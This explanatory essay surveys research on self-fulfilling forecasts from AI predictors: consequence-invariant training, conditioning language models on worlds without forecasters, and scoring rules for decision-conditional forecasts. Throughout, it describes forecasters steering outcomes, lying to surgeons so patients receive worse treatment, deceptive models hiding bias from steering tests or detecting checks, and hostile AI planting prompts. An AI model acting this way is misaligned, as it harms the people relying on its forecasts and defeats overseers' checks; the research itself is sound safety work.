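Bengio and colleagues call training consequence-invariant if the effects of deploying a predictor never influence which predictor training produces. The loss, the updates and the choice among saved versions must not depend on the real, predicted or desired effects of deployment. The system may still learn to predict consequences, as long as it is not rewarded for causing them. This rules out testing forecasters in different cities and keeping the one with the best record. Commercial developers may find the rule hard to follow, since they normally keep the products that work best for customers.

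The formal definition uses relabelled futures. Let *σ* be a one-to-one rearrangement of all possible worlds that leaves the past alone and preserves the prior probability of every event. Swapping heads and tails for a fair coin that nobody has tossed yet is a simple case. A predictor is consequence-invariant if, for every such *σ*,

*Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)*.

Training is consequence-invariant if relabelling the predictor before an update has the same effect as relabelling it afterwards. Bengio and colleagues prove that the posterior has this symmetry. A training process that rewarded predictors for bringing about one of two otherwise equivalent futures would lack this symmetry, because swapping the futures would change which predictor it rewarded.

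In their example, a number moves one step left or right at each moment. People publish the predictor's probability of a step to the right, and any forecast between 0.25 and 0.75 then comes true. An ordinary forecaster could use this to steer the number to any value. A consequence-invariant one has to treat left and right as mirror images. If it forecasts 0.6 when the number is 3, it has to forecast 0.4 when the number is −3. At zero it always has to forecast 0.5. It therefore cannot push the number towards 5 from both 3 and −3. It could still push the number towards zero from both, because zero is its own mirror image.

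So the definition protects only against steering towards outcomes that have an equally likely counterpart. Accepting a ruler and refusing one are hardly symmetric, because people's history and interests affect them differently. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the protection depends on how many suitable symmetries exist, which they do not analyse. They also acknowledge that consequence-invariance is difficult to test from a system's answers, and that the exact relation between the practical rule and the formal definition is still unknown.

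### The bound on dangerous predictors

Even a process with an honest target passes through imperfect predictors on the way, and one of these might be dangerous by chance. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if, with the scaffold's checks in place, using it would raise the log-odds of a listed harm by more than a set limit. They sort predictors into bands with similar losses and prove that, at every step of training,

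*probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell*.

*R_shell* is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any loss band before training. *C_bad* is the largest factor by which training multiplies that fraction within a band. If at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in any band, and training multiplies this by no more than 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous one is at most one in a million. The proof only averages over the bands. As Bengio and colleagues say, the theorem is simple algebra once you grant that *C_bad* has a limit. The theorem's usefulness therefore depends on whether the two numbers are small in practice.

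They expect *R_shell* to be tiny because serious harm usually takes many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a chatbot gradually damages the mental health of 100 users, which requires the predictor to misjudge 100 crucial messages to each user. If one predictor in a hundred makes any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the fraction that makes all 10,000 is 10 to the power −20,000.

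Bengio and colleagues offer this example only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem does not assume independence. But the fraction in the example depends almost entirely on the mistakes being independent. If one predictor in a hundred falsely believed that chatbots cannot make people dependent on them, that single belief could produce all 10,000 mistakes, and the fraction would be one in a hundred. Such a broad error might put the predictor in a band with a higher loss, but that would not improve the simple bound, because *R_shell* is the largest fraction in any band. An appendix gives a finer bound that treats each band separately, though Bengio and colleagues warn that it too can fail if harmful errors lie in directions where predictors vary a great deal with little effect on the loss.

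The argument from rarity covers harms that need many coordinated errors or very large ones. It applies especially poorly to forecasts of consent, because a single small error may cause the harm. If voters behave like those on the consent curve, moving one published forecast from 49 to 51 per cent is enough to produce a mandate.

The case for a small *C_bad* is that training contains no signal that points towards dangerous predictors, so it could favour them only by accident. Krueger and colleagues' results support part of this, since ordinary training mostly kept the incentive hidden. Their Q-learning result is a warning that a learner can act on an incentive its designers thought they had removed, but that learner's own moves generated its data, which a fixed dataset would prevent. Neither result shows how large *C_bad* would be for a very capable predictor. Bengio and colleagues propose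 comparing predictors with similar losses to test whether anything the training software responds to, such as the size of the updates, also identifies the dangerous ones.

People can test *R_shell* by training many predictors separately and searching each band for dangerous ones. Finding many would disprove the claim that they are rare, but finding none would not prove it, because the search may have missed some. Readers who doubt the whole argument can still use a weaker result that needs no limit on *C_bad*. With enough computation, the predictor approaches the posterior, and the system is then as safe as the posterior with the same checks. This gives no assurance about a predictor with less computation than that.

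The third premise is that the data and the prior are neutral, meaning that nobody chose them so that the honest answer leads to harm. Bengio and colleagues think this would be difficult to do deliberately and very unlikely to happen by accident, and they exclude such attacks from their analysis. A more ordinary worry for a forecast of consent is that whoever chooses the surveys, speeches and past votes for the dataset may have a stake in the result. If the selection made the unread baseline look like 55 per cent instead of 45, even an honest predictor would report the wrong figure, and consequence-invariant training would not correct it.

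The argument also does not cover errors caused by too little data or computation, or misuse. For example, a government could ask an honest predictor which announcement would win the most acceptance and then publish that one. Lu and Bengio therefore place the predictor inside a larger system with independent checks, monitoring and human approval.

The work sets out requirements for a design, not a finished system. It has no completed method for turning ordinary text into labelled claims and observations, and it does not measure *C_bad* or *R_shell*. The predictor would not start from an existing language model, so developers could not simply convert one.

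The safety argument covers a single predictor but not several that interact. Two organisations could each have an honest predictor and a scaffold with published criteria. If one organisation's criteria select a forecast of 20 per cent and the other's select 80 per cent, people will read both, and at least one forecast will be wrong.

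## Asking a predictive model about a world without the forecaster

Forecasters could not disturb one another's predictions if each predicted a world without forecasters, but operators can't create such a world to train on, even briefly. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) instead proposes taking a language model that has learned to predict ordinary text and using the prompt to specify which world it should predict. The method is mainly meant to produce AI safety research by predicting what human researchers would write, but the paper also applies it to self-fulfilling forecasts.

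### Cameras and backward inference

Hubinger and colleagues think of a language model as predicting what a set of cameras would record. They start from a model that predicts the images from a real camera in a vault that holds a diamond. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a screen showing it in front of the lens, the image doesn't change, so you can't tell from even a perfect prediction of the image whether the diamond is still there.

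A language model's "camera" is the whole process that turns events into training text. Somebody writes about an event, a website publishes the text, and developers collect and filter it. To predict the text well, the model needs some representation of the world that produced it.

An observation conditional is an observation that operators give the model as if a camera had recorded it. The model then predicts what else the camera would record. Let *x* be the text in the prompt, *y* a possible continuation and *w* a possible history of the world. An ideal predictor adds up, over all histories,

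*P(y | x) = Σ P(w | x) P(y | w, x)*,

where *P(w | x)* is proportional to *P(w) P(x | w)*. A history gains weight if it was likely to begin with and likely to produce the text in the prompt.

The model therefore infers earlier events from later ones, as well as later events from earlier ones. If somebody digs up buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, it was almost certainly there yesterday. Hubinger and colleagues give another example, in which a model receives evidence that Evan Hubinger is moving away from the San Francisco Bay Area. With little information about him, the model may infer that he is going home to his family, but if it has information that he grew up in the Bay Area, it may instead infer that there has been an earthquake.

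The Scientist AI predictor treats its published forecasts as interventions, so conditioning on a forecast does not change its estimates of the past. Those estimates would change if it conditioned on the forecast as an observation, and the same effect causes problems for forecasts that are conditional on a decision.

### Removing the forecaster

A model trained on old text may still take account of its own influence. Hubinger and colleagues worry that a model asked about the future may start to reason about its own effect, since its training text is full of people reasoning about how forecasts change events. It might stop after a few steps or search for a fixed point. If it also seeks accuracy, it may favour predictable outcomes. These could include people dying, since, as Hubinger and colleagues point out, live humans are harder to predict than dead ones.

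One remedy is a prompt in which people ignored the model's answer. But people rarely ignore a powerful predictor, so the model may infer that something strange has happened, such as a deceptive AI taking over. Hubinger and colleagues prefer that the operators actually commit to letting a random draw decide whether they look at the answer, then condition the model on the draw telling them not to look. This is close to a counterfactual oracle, but it uses a prompt instead of training on hidden forecasts.

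Other AI systems might still predict the hidden answer, and people might read those predictions. Hubinger and colleagues therefore see more hope in conditioning on a world without powerful AI. The prompt could describe a disaster that destroyed the factories that make computer chips, a conflict that broke their supply chains, or an "AI winter", a long period of little progress. They also consider a nuclear war that some safety researchers survive. These events only have to be reasonably likely by the model's own estimate, not desirable.

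The operators could also ask about a time before the model existed, when its forecast could not have affected anything. But if the model has information that it exists, every history it generates may lead to its own creation. And if its training data cover the period, it has to disregard what actually happened.

### A ballot with no forecaster

Take an invented ballot. The operators give the model a newspaper article, dated the morning after the vote, that breaks off just before the result. The journalist explains that the country has voted on whether to accept the rule of an AI system that the government plans to build. She mentions that no AI system capable of forecasting the vote exists anywhere. (The ballot has to be about a planned system, because nobody in this world has built one.)

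A good model would infer several possible reasons why there is no forecaster:

- Research may have gone more slowly. Voters would then be much like the real ones but with less experience of AI, so acceptance might be slightly below the unread baseline of 45 per cent.
- The country may have joined a worldwide ban on powerful AI, perhaps after a frightening accident. Voters who supported the ban would probably reject an AI ruler, although a ballot on the question could also be a sign that the ban has become unpopular.
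- A disaster may have destroyed the chip factories. People who have lost a working government might accept any competent replacement, or they might rally round the leaders they still have.

The figures below are illustrative. The second column gives the model's probability for each reason before it receives the article, and the third gives the chance that the article would appear in a world where that reason holds.

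| Why no forecaster exists | Probability before | Chance of the article | Probability after | Share that accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower research | 10% | 1% | 50% | 44% |
| Ban | 3% | 2% | 30% | 25% |
| Disaster | 1% | 4% | 20% | 60% |

In the other 86 per cent of cases a forecaster exists, and an honest, well-informed journalist would not have written the article. Multiplying the second and third columns gives 0.10, 0.06 and 0.04 per cent, which add up to 0.2 per cent. Dividing each by that total gives the fourth column. The average of the three vote shares, weighted by those probabilities, is 41.5 per cent.

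So the model forecasts 41.5 per cent even though 45 per cent of the real voters would accept if nobody read a forecast. The model has made no mistake, because the prompt removed the forecaster and also replaced the voters with people who have a different history.

Small additions to the article could move the forecast much further. If the journalist mentions food rationing, the disaster becomes far more likely and the forecast rises towards 60 per cent, which would be a mandate. If she mentions the police unit that enforces the ban, the forecast falls towards 25 per cent. Whoever writes the prompt can therefore choose the forecast without telling the model anything about how people should vote.

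The operators could look for a reason for the missing forecast that reveals nothing about the voters. Suppose the journalist reports instead that forecasters exist, but a public lottery decided that nobody would see a forecast for this ballot. Nothing about the voters caused the lottery's result, so a good model would answer 45 per cent. This works only if the lottery covers every forecaster that people might consult.

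### A test for steering

In an appendix on signs of agency, Hubinger and colleagues suggest a test for self-fulfilling prophecies. The tester tells the model that people will try to do whatever it predicts, then asks about something complicated, such as which experiment the researchers will run next and what they will find. If the answers are biased towards simple experiments, the model may be steering towards a future that is easy to predict. The tester then tells the model that people will ignore its answer and asks again. If the bias disappears, this is evidence that the model was using its influence.

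Even an honest forecaster of consent answers differently when people will read the forecast, so a change in the answer would not be enough to show steering. An answer of 95 per cent on the consent curve would be suspicious, but the tester could not tell that it was false without knowing the reaction curve.

Hubinger and colleagues intend the test for models with no training on such questions beyond ordinary text prediction, because developers could train a model to give the desired answers. They also warn that a deceptive model could hide the bias, so passing the test would not show that a model is safe.

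### Text from another AI

As AI systems improve, a model has more reason to attribute impressive text to a machine. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a record of an exceptionally strong chess game. If the game was played in 1990, the players were most likely human, but if it was played in 2022, at least one of them was almost certainly a computer. They also had a version of GPT-3.5 write an essay about the future of AI, and the model ended the essay by attributing it to "an AI writer". That version had been trained further after learning to predict text, which may have encouraged the answer.

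One worry is that a model asked for something beyond human ability will predict what a hostile superintelligence would write, and that readers will then act on it. One proposed safeguard is to ask only for things that people could have produced. Any newspaper could print a vote share, so the worry is weaker here than it is for a complete solution to AI safety. But a hostile AI might still have a reason to plant a false vote share.

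The size of the problem depends on how unlikely the prompt is. Let *m* be the probability the model gives to a hostile AI already controlling what its cameras record, and *c* the probability of the prompt if there is no such AI. If the AI would be certain to plant the text in the prompt, then the probability that it did so is

*m / (m + (1 − m)c)*.

The article about the ballot had a probability of 0.2 per cent. If *m* is 0.1 per cent, the chance that a hostile AI planted the article is one in three. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that no prompt should be less likely than *m*, because a hostile AI would then be at least as good an explanation as any other.

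The lottery works better if it is already running and only the result of the draw is uncertain. The chance of a hostile AI is about 9 per cent if the draw hides 1 forecast in 100, and about 0.2 per cent if it hides half of them. Hiding fewer forecasts leaves more for users but makes a hostile AI a more likely explanation for the prompt. A hostile AI could not have arranged the result of a truly random draw, but the operators can give the model only evidence, not proof, that the draw was random.

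The formula overstates the danger if a hostile AI doesn't know which prompt to prepare for. If the AI would have planted this article only 1 time in 100, the one-in-three chance falls to about 0.5 per cent. Hubinger and colleagues make the general point that a future AI could not anticipate every prompt exactly. Still, *m* is the model's estimate, not the operators', and it will probably rise as real AI systems become more powerful.

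Developers could also try to remove all AI-written text from the training data, in the hope that the model learns never to predict any, but they would have to catch nearly all of it. Hubinger and colleagues add that a hostile AI could persuade people to write what it wanted.

### Observations in place of facts

The operators can show the model an article about a world without forecasters, but they can't make it assume that no forecasters exist. The article might be fiction, a hoax or a prompt that somebody wrote to test a model. The journalist in the worked example was honest, but if the model thinks the text is a short story, it will predict whatever result makes a good story.

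Hubinger and colleagues found signs of this problem in informal tests of GPT-3.5. The model often judged newspaper articles to be fake if they were dated after 2022, even when it had accepted the same articles with earlier dates. It might reject an article dated 2050 but accept the same article dated 2100. It also missed real clues that an article was fake, such as snow in New York in July. These tests show how crudely a model of that generation used dates, but they are too old to be strong evidence about current models.

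One reply is to give the model more observations. Developers could label all training text with its true date and web address, so that a prompt can specify a reliable newspaper on a particular day. Operators could also add several independent reports of the same ballot. Such reports are likely if the story is true and unlikely if it is fiction, so adding them makes fiction a much worse explanation of the prompt. They do not help against an AI that could forge all of them.

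Tools for changing a model's internal picture of the world would solve the problem more directly, because researchers could remove the forecaster from that picture without changing the voters. Hubinger and colleagues would welcome such tools but do not consider them strictly necessary for their approach.

### No result to compare with

Nobody can score a forecast of an election in an imagined country, because the election never produces a result. This gives a deceptive model more freedom in how it answers. Hubinger and colleagues accept this but think occasional checks against real results would offer little protection. A deceptive model might detect when people are checking, or deceive them on the chance that they won't check, and a single bad answer might be enough to cause a catastrophe. Hubinger and colleagues would rather prevent deceptive models from arising, and they think a simple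 goal like prediction makes that easier.

Another suggested check is whether an imagined history unfolds believably. For example, one could ask the model to describe the months before the election and look for events that make no sense. This would catch gross errors, but not a difference of a few points in the vote.

Operators can directly check forecasts conditioned on a lottery, because a real lottery sometimes hides a forecast that they can then score against an actual vote. They have only indirect checks on forecasts for a world where nobody ever built powerful AI, such as how well the model predicts old ballots it has not seen.

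### Are present language models still predictors?

All this assumes that the model is a predictor. Models learn to predict text during pre-training, the first stage of training. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that people approve of or that pass automatic checks. Hubinger and colleagues considered it plausible but uncertain that a model remains a predictor after reinforcement learning from human feedback, and that this training only selects the condition its predictions are based on.

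They point to a mathematical result by Tomek Korbak and Ethan Perez. Developers often add a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its pre-trained behaviour. If *P₀(y)* is the pre-trained probability of an answer, *r(y)* its reward and *β* the strength of the penalty, the best possible model gives the answer a probability proportional to

*P₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)*.

This formula has the form of Bayes' rule, with the pre-trained model as the starting belief and the reward as the evidence. But the reward is evidence only that somebody approved of the answer. If raters prefer a forecast of 80 per cent to one of 45 per cent, and the difference in reward equals *β*, training multiplies the odds that the model answers 80 rather than 45 by about 2.7, regardless of what voters think. Real training also departs from the formula, as models often settle on a few highly rated answers where the formula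 would keep more variety.

More recent evidence comes from Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, published on Anthropic's research blog. They argue that pre-training teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that later training mostly refines one of them, the Assistant that users talk to. Several experiments support this:

- Models that learn to write insecure code for ordinary requests also start to express a wish to harm people, as if they had inferred that the Assistant is malicious. If the requests in training explicitly ask for insecure code, this does not happen.
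- A model learned from written statements that an assistant called Pangolin replies in German. When researchers told it to respond as Pangolin, it replied in German without ever having practised doing so.
- Internal features that researchers find in pre-trained models usually keep their meaning after later training. When researchers strengthen a feature that is active in text about sycophantic people, the Assistant becomes sycophantic too.

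These results are good evidence that later training builds on what the model learned from prediction. The first two resemble backward inference, since the model seems to infer what kind of character would produce its training text. But the results concern the Assistant's character and behaviour, not whether the model still gives accurate probabilities for events in an imagined world. Marks and colleagues are also unsure how complete their account is.

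Even if the account is complete, it creates a difficulty for this design. The Assistant is an AI character, so a user who asks it about the ballot gets a prediction of what an AI would reply, not of what a newspaper would print. Predictions of such a character can also reflect stories about AI. When Marks and colleagues began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about hiding a secret goal, the model continued that the goal was making paperclips, a stock example from stories about dangerous AI. Hubinger and colleagues had advised against training models to act as AIs because such training leads them to predict what an AI would do.

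The account may also stop being true as developers use more reinforcement learning. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *The Persona Selection Model* considers this question especially important and points to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which such training has a significant effect once it uses more compute than pre-training.

In early 2024, Hubinger attributed the most risk of catastrophe to this later training. He recalls his estimates for three possible causes in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. He put the risk from scaling up pre-trained models alone at 5 to 10 per cent, and the risk from reinforcement learning that accidentally selects a harmful character at 10 to 15 per cent. He put the risk from extensive training that rewards results on long tasks in the world at 20 to 25 per cent, because it might select agents with goals of their own. These are one researcher's judgements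 about catastrophe, and they don't measure how far a model has stopped being a predictor.

A commenter in the Alignment Forum discussion of *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* agrees that training a model purely on prediction should produce a predictor, but doubts that it would remain one once people used it. This is because users would ask it to predict what an intelligent agent would do to reach some goal, and developers already use reinforcement learning to turn such models into effective agents.

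The description therefore fits a model best straight after pre-training and worst after long training on real-world tasks. Operators who wanted to try this design would do better to give the unfinished article to a pre-trained model than to ask a commercial assistant how the vote would go.

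## Forecasts conditional on the decision they inform

If a forecast affects the outcome only through somebody's decision, operators can ask for a separate forecast for each option instead of imagining a world without the forecaster. Forecasts often affect outcomes this way in hospitals. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes how a forecast that a patient will probably die can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, so the patient dies. A forecast that a patient will soon be back in hospital can instead prevent that return by prompting follow-up care.

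Suppose surgeons ask how likely a patient is to survive if they operate and if they give a drug instead. The forecasts may change which treatment they choose, but once they have operated, the patient's chances depend on the operation, not on the forecasts.

### The separating condition

Call the forecast *F*, the decision *A* and the outcome *Y*. Boeken and colleagues call the outcome forecast-invariant, given the decision, if

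*P(Y | A, do(F)) = P(Y | A)*.

Once you know the decision, changing the forecast makes no further difference to the outcome. This holds if the forecast can influence the outcome only through the decision, and nothing hidden influences both the decision and the outcome.

Conditioning a forecast on the decision can make a correct forecast possible where none existed. In an example from Boeken and colleagues, policy makers impose social distancing whenever the forecast probability of many Covid-19 cases is above one half, and distancing always works. A high forecast is then followed by few cases and a low one by many, so no single probability is correct. But the conditional forecast "many cases without distancing, few with it" is correct whatever the policy makers do. Boeken and colleagues also prove that if you know only which variables influence which, you can be sure a correct forecast exists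 only when the decision separates the forecast from the outcome.

It is easy to overlook factors that influence both the decision and the outcome but are hidden from the forecaster. Suppose half the patients are fit and half are frail, and the operation saves 90 per cent of the fit and 50 per cent of the frail. The surgeons can see who is fit, but the forecaster can't. If the forecast survival rate for the operation is at least 80 per cent, the surgeons operate on everyone and 70 per cent survive. If it is lower, they operate only on fit patients, and 90 per cent of those survive. No forecast for the operation is correct, because the decision to operate is also evidence about the patient's health, and the forecast changes how strong that evidence is. The remedy is to give separate forecasts for fit and frail patients, and Boeken and colleagues extend their results to such forecasts.

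The options also have to be specific enough. In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2024) gives the example of a professor who asks for a forecast about each nearby restaurant but not each dish. The forecaster can still influence what the professor orders, for instance by predicting a disappointing meal so that he picks something cheap.

### Why ordinary scoring still fails

The surgeons learn what happens only under the treatment they choose, so a forecaster can gain by influencing which of its forecasts they test. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example from Othman and Sandholm, who analysed this problem in 2010. In medical terms, half of all patients would survive the operation and a quarter would survive on the drug, and the surgeons choose the treatment with the higher forecast.

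An honest forecaster announces a 50 per cent chance of survival with the operation and 25 per cent with the drug. The surgeons operate, and the forecaster's expected quadratic loss is 0.25. If it instead announces 20 per cent for the operation and 25 per cent for the drug, the surgeons give the drug and its expected loss falls to about 0.19, because the outcome is easier to predict with the drug. The lie halves the patient's chance of survival. Nobody can detect it from the records, because the forecast for the drug is correct and the forecast for the operation is never tested.

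Boeken and colleagues prove that no ordinary scoring rule prevents this for every way of making decisions, even when the forecast affects the outcome only through the decision. Their theorem covers every rule under which a slightly false forecast of a predictable outcome can score better than a true forecast of an unpredictable one, including the quadratic and logarithmic rules. The proof uses a decision maker who chooses the predictable option only after hearing the false forecast. For example, surgeons might give the drug only if the forecast is at most 40 per cent for the operation and at least 40 per cent for the drug. A forecaster that announces 40 per cent for both has an expected loss of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for an honest one. Now even the forecast that the surgeons test is false. If they choose at random a third of the time, the false forecasts still have a lower expected loss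 than the honest ones, 0.22 against 0.24.

Real surgeons don't choose treatments this way. The theorem shows that no scoring rule works for every decision maker, but one may still work for those who pick the best option.

### Paying for good results

One solution from Boeken and colleagues rewards the forecaster with the utility that results from the decision, for instance 1 if the patient survives and 0 otherwise. It applies when the decision maker always picks the option with the highest expected utility according to the forecasts. The forecaster then does best when the surgeons choose the best treatment, and honest forecasts lead them to it. But under this scheme, which Oesterheld and Conitzer studied earlier, a forecaster that announces 90 and 10 per cent gets the same reward as one that announces 50 and 25, because both lead to the operation.

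Boeken and colleagues therefore add a small reward for accuracy. If the expected utilities of any two options differ by more than *Δ*, the forecaster receives

*U + Δ × S*,

where *U* is the utility that results and *S* is a strictly proper score between 0 and 1 for the forecast that the decision maker tested. The accuracy reward is too small to make a worse treatment worth recommending. In the example the gap is 0.25, so *Δ* can be 0.2. With the quadratic rule, honesty earns an expected 0.65. Exaggerating the operation's success rate to 90 per cent earns about 0.62, and steering the surgeons to the drug earns about 0.41.

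In *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) consider asking a single expert for only a recommendation. They prove that for a broad class of preferences, including maximising expected value, a suitable payment can make the expert recommend the option the decision maker would most prefer.

Both methods require the decision maker to write down what counts as a good result. Hudson objects that this is often difficult, and that the method can fail if the outcome changes what the decision maker wants or how honestly they report it. The payment also gives the forecaster a stake in the outcome, which oracle designers wanted to avoid. An AI system rewarded for every survivor has a reason to use any means it can find to make patients survive, or to make the records show that they did.

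### Charging only for the error

The other solution from Boeken and colleagues doesn't require anyone to define a good result. It extends their penalty for forecast error alone to forecasts with several options. This penalty removes the reward for making people predictable. Operators calculate it separately for each treatment group, then average it over all patients. Every treatment used must have at least two patients. Boeken and colleagues give a similar formula for outcomes measured on a scale, such as blood pressure. They prove that the expected penalty is lowest when the forecasts for the chosen options are correct, provided that such forecasts exist.

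But this does not make the forecaster honest about the options nobody chooses. Announcing 20 and 25 per cent now has an expected charge of zero, and so does announcing 50 and 25. The forecaster no longer gains by sending patients to the worse treatment, but it doesn't lose either, so any slight further preference could decide whether it does so. Honest forecasts become the single best answer only if the surgeons sometimes use each treatment regardless of the forecasts.

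The same requirement makes retraining safe. If the forecast affects the outcome only through the decision, results gathered under an old, mistaken forecast are still good evidence about each treatment. Boeken and colleagues prove that one round of retraining then produces the correct forecast, given enough data and a model able to represent the truth, and that further rounds leave it unchanged.

### Random decisions and weighted scores

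An older remedy comes from decision markets, which Hanson proposed in 1999. Traders forecast the result of each option, the decision maker chooses one, and the market pays only for forecasts about the chosen option. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, shows how traders can exploit this rule. Suppose a manager wants to hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish a project on time. The market gives developer A a 60 per cent chance and developer B 80 per cent. A trader agrees about B but believes A's chance is 70 per cent. The market pays traders for improving on earlier forecasts, so this trader earns nothing if the manager hires B. The trader can profit by raising the forecast for A to 70 per cent and falsely giving B a lower chance, so that the manager hires A.

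Chen and colleagues solve the problem by having the decision maker choose at random, with known probabilities. If option *a* has probability *d* and the ordinary score for its forecast is *s*, the market pays *s/d* when the decision maker chooses *a*. That happens with probability *d*, so the option contributes *d × s/d = s* to the expected payment, and a forecaster gains nothing by changing that probability. Every option needs some chance of being chosen, because otherwise a forecaster could say anything about an option that would never be chosen.

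Suppose the surgeons operate 99 per cent of the time and give the drug 1 per cent of the time. Losses under the drug then count 100 times over, and losses under the operation count about 1.01 times. An honest forecaster faces these possibilities:

| Result | Probability | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|
| Operation, whether or not the patient survives | 99% | 0.2525 |
| Drug, and the patient dies | 0.75% | 6.25 |
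| Drug, and the patient survives | 0.25% | 56.25 |

An honest forecaster's average loss is 0.4375. Announcing 20 per cent for the operation raises it to 0.5275, even if the surgeons respond by giving nearly everyone the drug, so the forecaster no longer gains by lying. But the variance of the honest forecaster's loss is about 8.1, compared with about 0.1 if the surgeons chose each treatment half the time. One unlikely survivor on the drug adds as much to that loss as more than 200 operations.

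This makes it slow to learn which forecaster is better. To show by two standard errors that a forecast of 35 per cent for the drug is worse than the correct 25, the operators would need about 30,000 patients, compared with about 600 if they chose each treatment equally often. In both cases about 300 patients take the drug, and about 75 who would have survived an operation die. Making random choices rarer spreads these deaths over more patients but does not reduce the number of deaths.

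Chen and colleagues prove that the most the decision maker might have to pay grows without limit as the smallest probability of choosing an option approaches zero, so the budget sets a minimum probability. If the largest unweighted payment for an option is £100 and the budget is £10,000, that option needs a probability of at least 1 per cent. They also concede that it is hard to believe a decision maker would follow the method, since a manager who has just learned which developer is faster will want to hire that person. Hudson adds that people cannot credibly promise to take a terrible option at random, and may not know the exact probabilities with which they choose.

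Other researchers have looked for ways to avoid the randomness. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes scoring forecasts of a proxy for each option's result, one that can be observed whichever option the decision maker picks. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) describes a setting in which forecasters report at the same time without seeing one another's reports, so none of them can be sure which option will win. Under certain conditions, this uncertainty serves the same purpose as a random draw.

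### Forecasters who compete

Hudson uses several forecasters in a different way, by making them compete for a fixed total reward. Each one receives its own score minus the average score of the others:

*reward = own score − average score of the other forecasters*.

If the surgeons choose the more predictable treatment, every forecaster's score rises by the same amount and the difference between their scores stays the same, so no forecaster gains by making the outcome predictable.

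Hudson's main theorem concerns surgeons who take the most favourable forecast anyone gives for each treatment, then choose the treatment that looks best. If there are at least two forecasters and they all know the true probabilities, honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can do better by changing only their own report. In every equilibrium, the surgeons choose the best treatment and every forecaster is honest about that treatment. Forecasters have no incentive to lie about the other treatments, but no strict incentive to be honest about them either.

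The proof shows that a forecaster can outscore a rival who tells any harmful lie. If both forecasters announce 20 per cent for the operation, one of them can switch to the true 50. The surgeons then operate, and the honest forecaster outscores the other by an average of 0.09. If one forecaster claims that the drug saves 60 per cent, the surgeons give the drug even if the other says the true 25, and the honest forecaster wins by an average of about 0.12.

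Hudson also proves that among symmetric rules, which treat all outcomes alike and so don't require anyone to say which are good, only this kind of competition guarantees the result. Developers are therefore unlikely to arrive at it by accident. The surgeons can handle a large set of options by repeatedly splitting it in half and asking which half to keep, which takes about ten questions for 1,000 options. If they also want honest forecasts for treatments they don't expect to choose, they can choose at random among the ones they would be willing to use, so they never risk a disastrous one.

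The assumption that every forecaster knows the truth is strong. Suppose a forecaster believes that developer A has a 70 per cent chance of finishing on time and developer B an 80 per cent chance, and a rival forecaster announces 50 and 80. If the first forecaster also announces 80 for B and B gets the job, the two tie. If it instead claims 81 per cent for A, the manager hires A, and the forecaster expects to beat its rival by about 0.03, because 81 is closer than 50 to the 70 it believes. A forecaster can thus gain by steering the decision towards whatever it knows most about, as in Hanson's markets. Hudson leaves the case of forecasters with different information to future work.

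Copies of one model would have the same information, but the theorem also assumes that each forecaster treats the others' reports as fixed. If two copies each reason that the other's report will match their own, both expect a reward of zero for any answer, so the scoring gives them no incentive to report honestly.

Hudson tested the method in a toy environment with eight options and eight outcomes. A small neural network with random weights set the true probabilities, and an artificial decision maker favoured options forecast to turn out better. Hudson deliberately let the forecasting model learn from its effect on the decision during training. Without competition, the model became very accurate about the options chosen but less accurate about options in general, and the decision maker's results soon stopped improving. Models that competed against a copy of themselves improved on all three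 measures.

In another test, Hudson started with models that had already learned to manipulate the decision. Competition between two slightly different versions of a model removed more of this behaviour, and faster, than a stop-gradient that hid the forecast's effect on the decision. When the two versions were identical, competition worked only about as well as the stop-gradient. These results suggest that the method can work despite small disagreements between forecasters, but Hudson has not tried it on real data or on forecasters with very different knowledge.

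### When no decision stands in between

Conditioning a forecast on a decision removes only the influence that the forecast has through that decision. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that a bank could condition its default forecasts on the interest rate it charges, so that the effect of a higher rate no longer distorts them. But customers may also change how they pay their bills because they know about the model, and conditioning on the rate doesn't remove that effect. Boeken and colleagues also acknowledge that the separating condition may be hard to justify in practice.

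In a bank run, or a vote on an AI system's authority, the people who read the forecast also produce the outcome. A forecast conditional on what they do leaves nothing to predict, and nobody can randomize their choices. Penalizing the forecaster only for error still makes a self-fulfilling forecast its best answer, but doesn't determine which self-fulfilling forecast it gives.

Competition can remove even that much honesty. Suppose two forecasters predict the share of depositors who will withdraw their money, and the public sees the average of their forecasts. If the average is below 50 per cent, 20 per cent of depositors withdraw; otherwise, 80 per cent do. If both forecast 80 per cent, both are exactly right. But if one switches to 10 per cent, the average falls to 45 and only 20 per cent withdraw. The forecaster that switched wins because it is off by 10 points and its rival by 60. If both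 forecast 20 per cent, either can win by the same margin by switching to 90. When surgeons acted on the forecasts, a forecaster could change which treatment the patient received but not how well that treatment worked, so it could not make an honest rival wrong.

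## Whether an unread forecast answers the right question

In a vote, the people who read a forecast also produce its outcome, so there is no separate decision to condition the forecast on. A counterfactual oracle can still forecast the vote, and it has nothing to gain from steering it because it is rewarded only when its forecast stays hidden. But the forecast then describes a vote in which nobody read it. Heitzig objects that this is the wrong world to describe. Anyone who reads the forecast knows that it assumes no readers, and they already knew this assumption would be false when they asked, because they planned to read it.

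In Heitzig's example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed. Her chance is 40 per cent if nobody reads a forecast, so a counterfactual oracle answers 0.4. When she and her investors read this, they lose some confidence, and her chance drops to about 31 per cent. To decide whether to keep going, she needs to know her chance after everyone has read the answer.

In *Contest*, Armstrong had already conceded much of this about his own design. He wrote that the oracle's answer may mean nothing real to its readers because "it's about another world, that we don't inhabit".

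### Questions an unread forecast can answer

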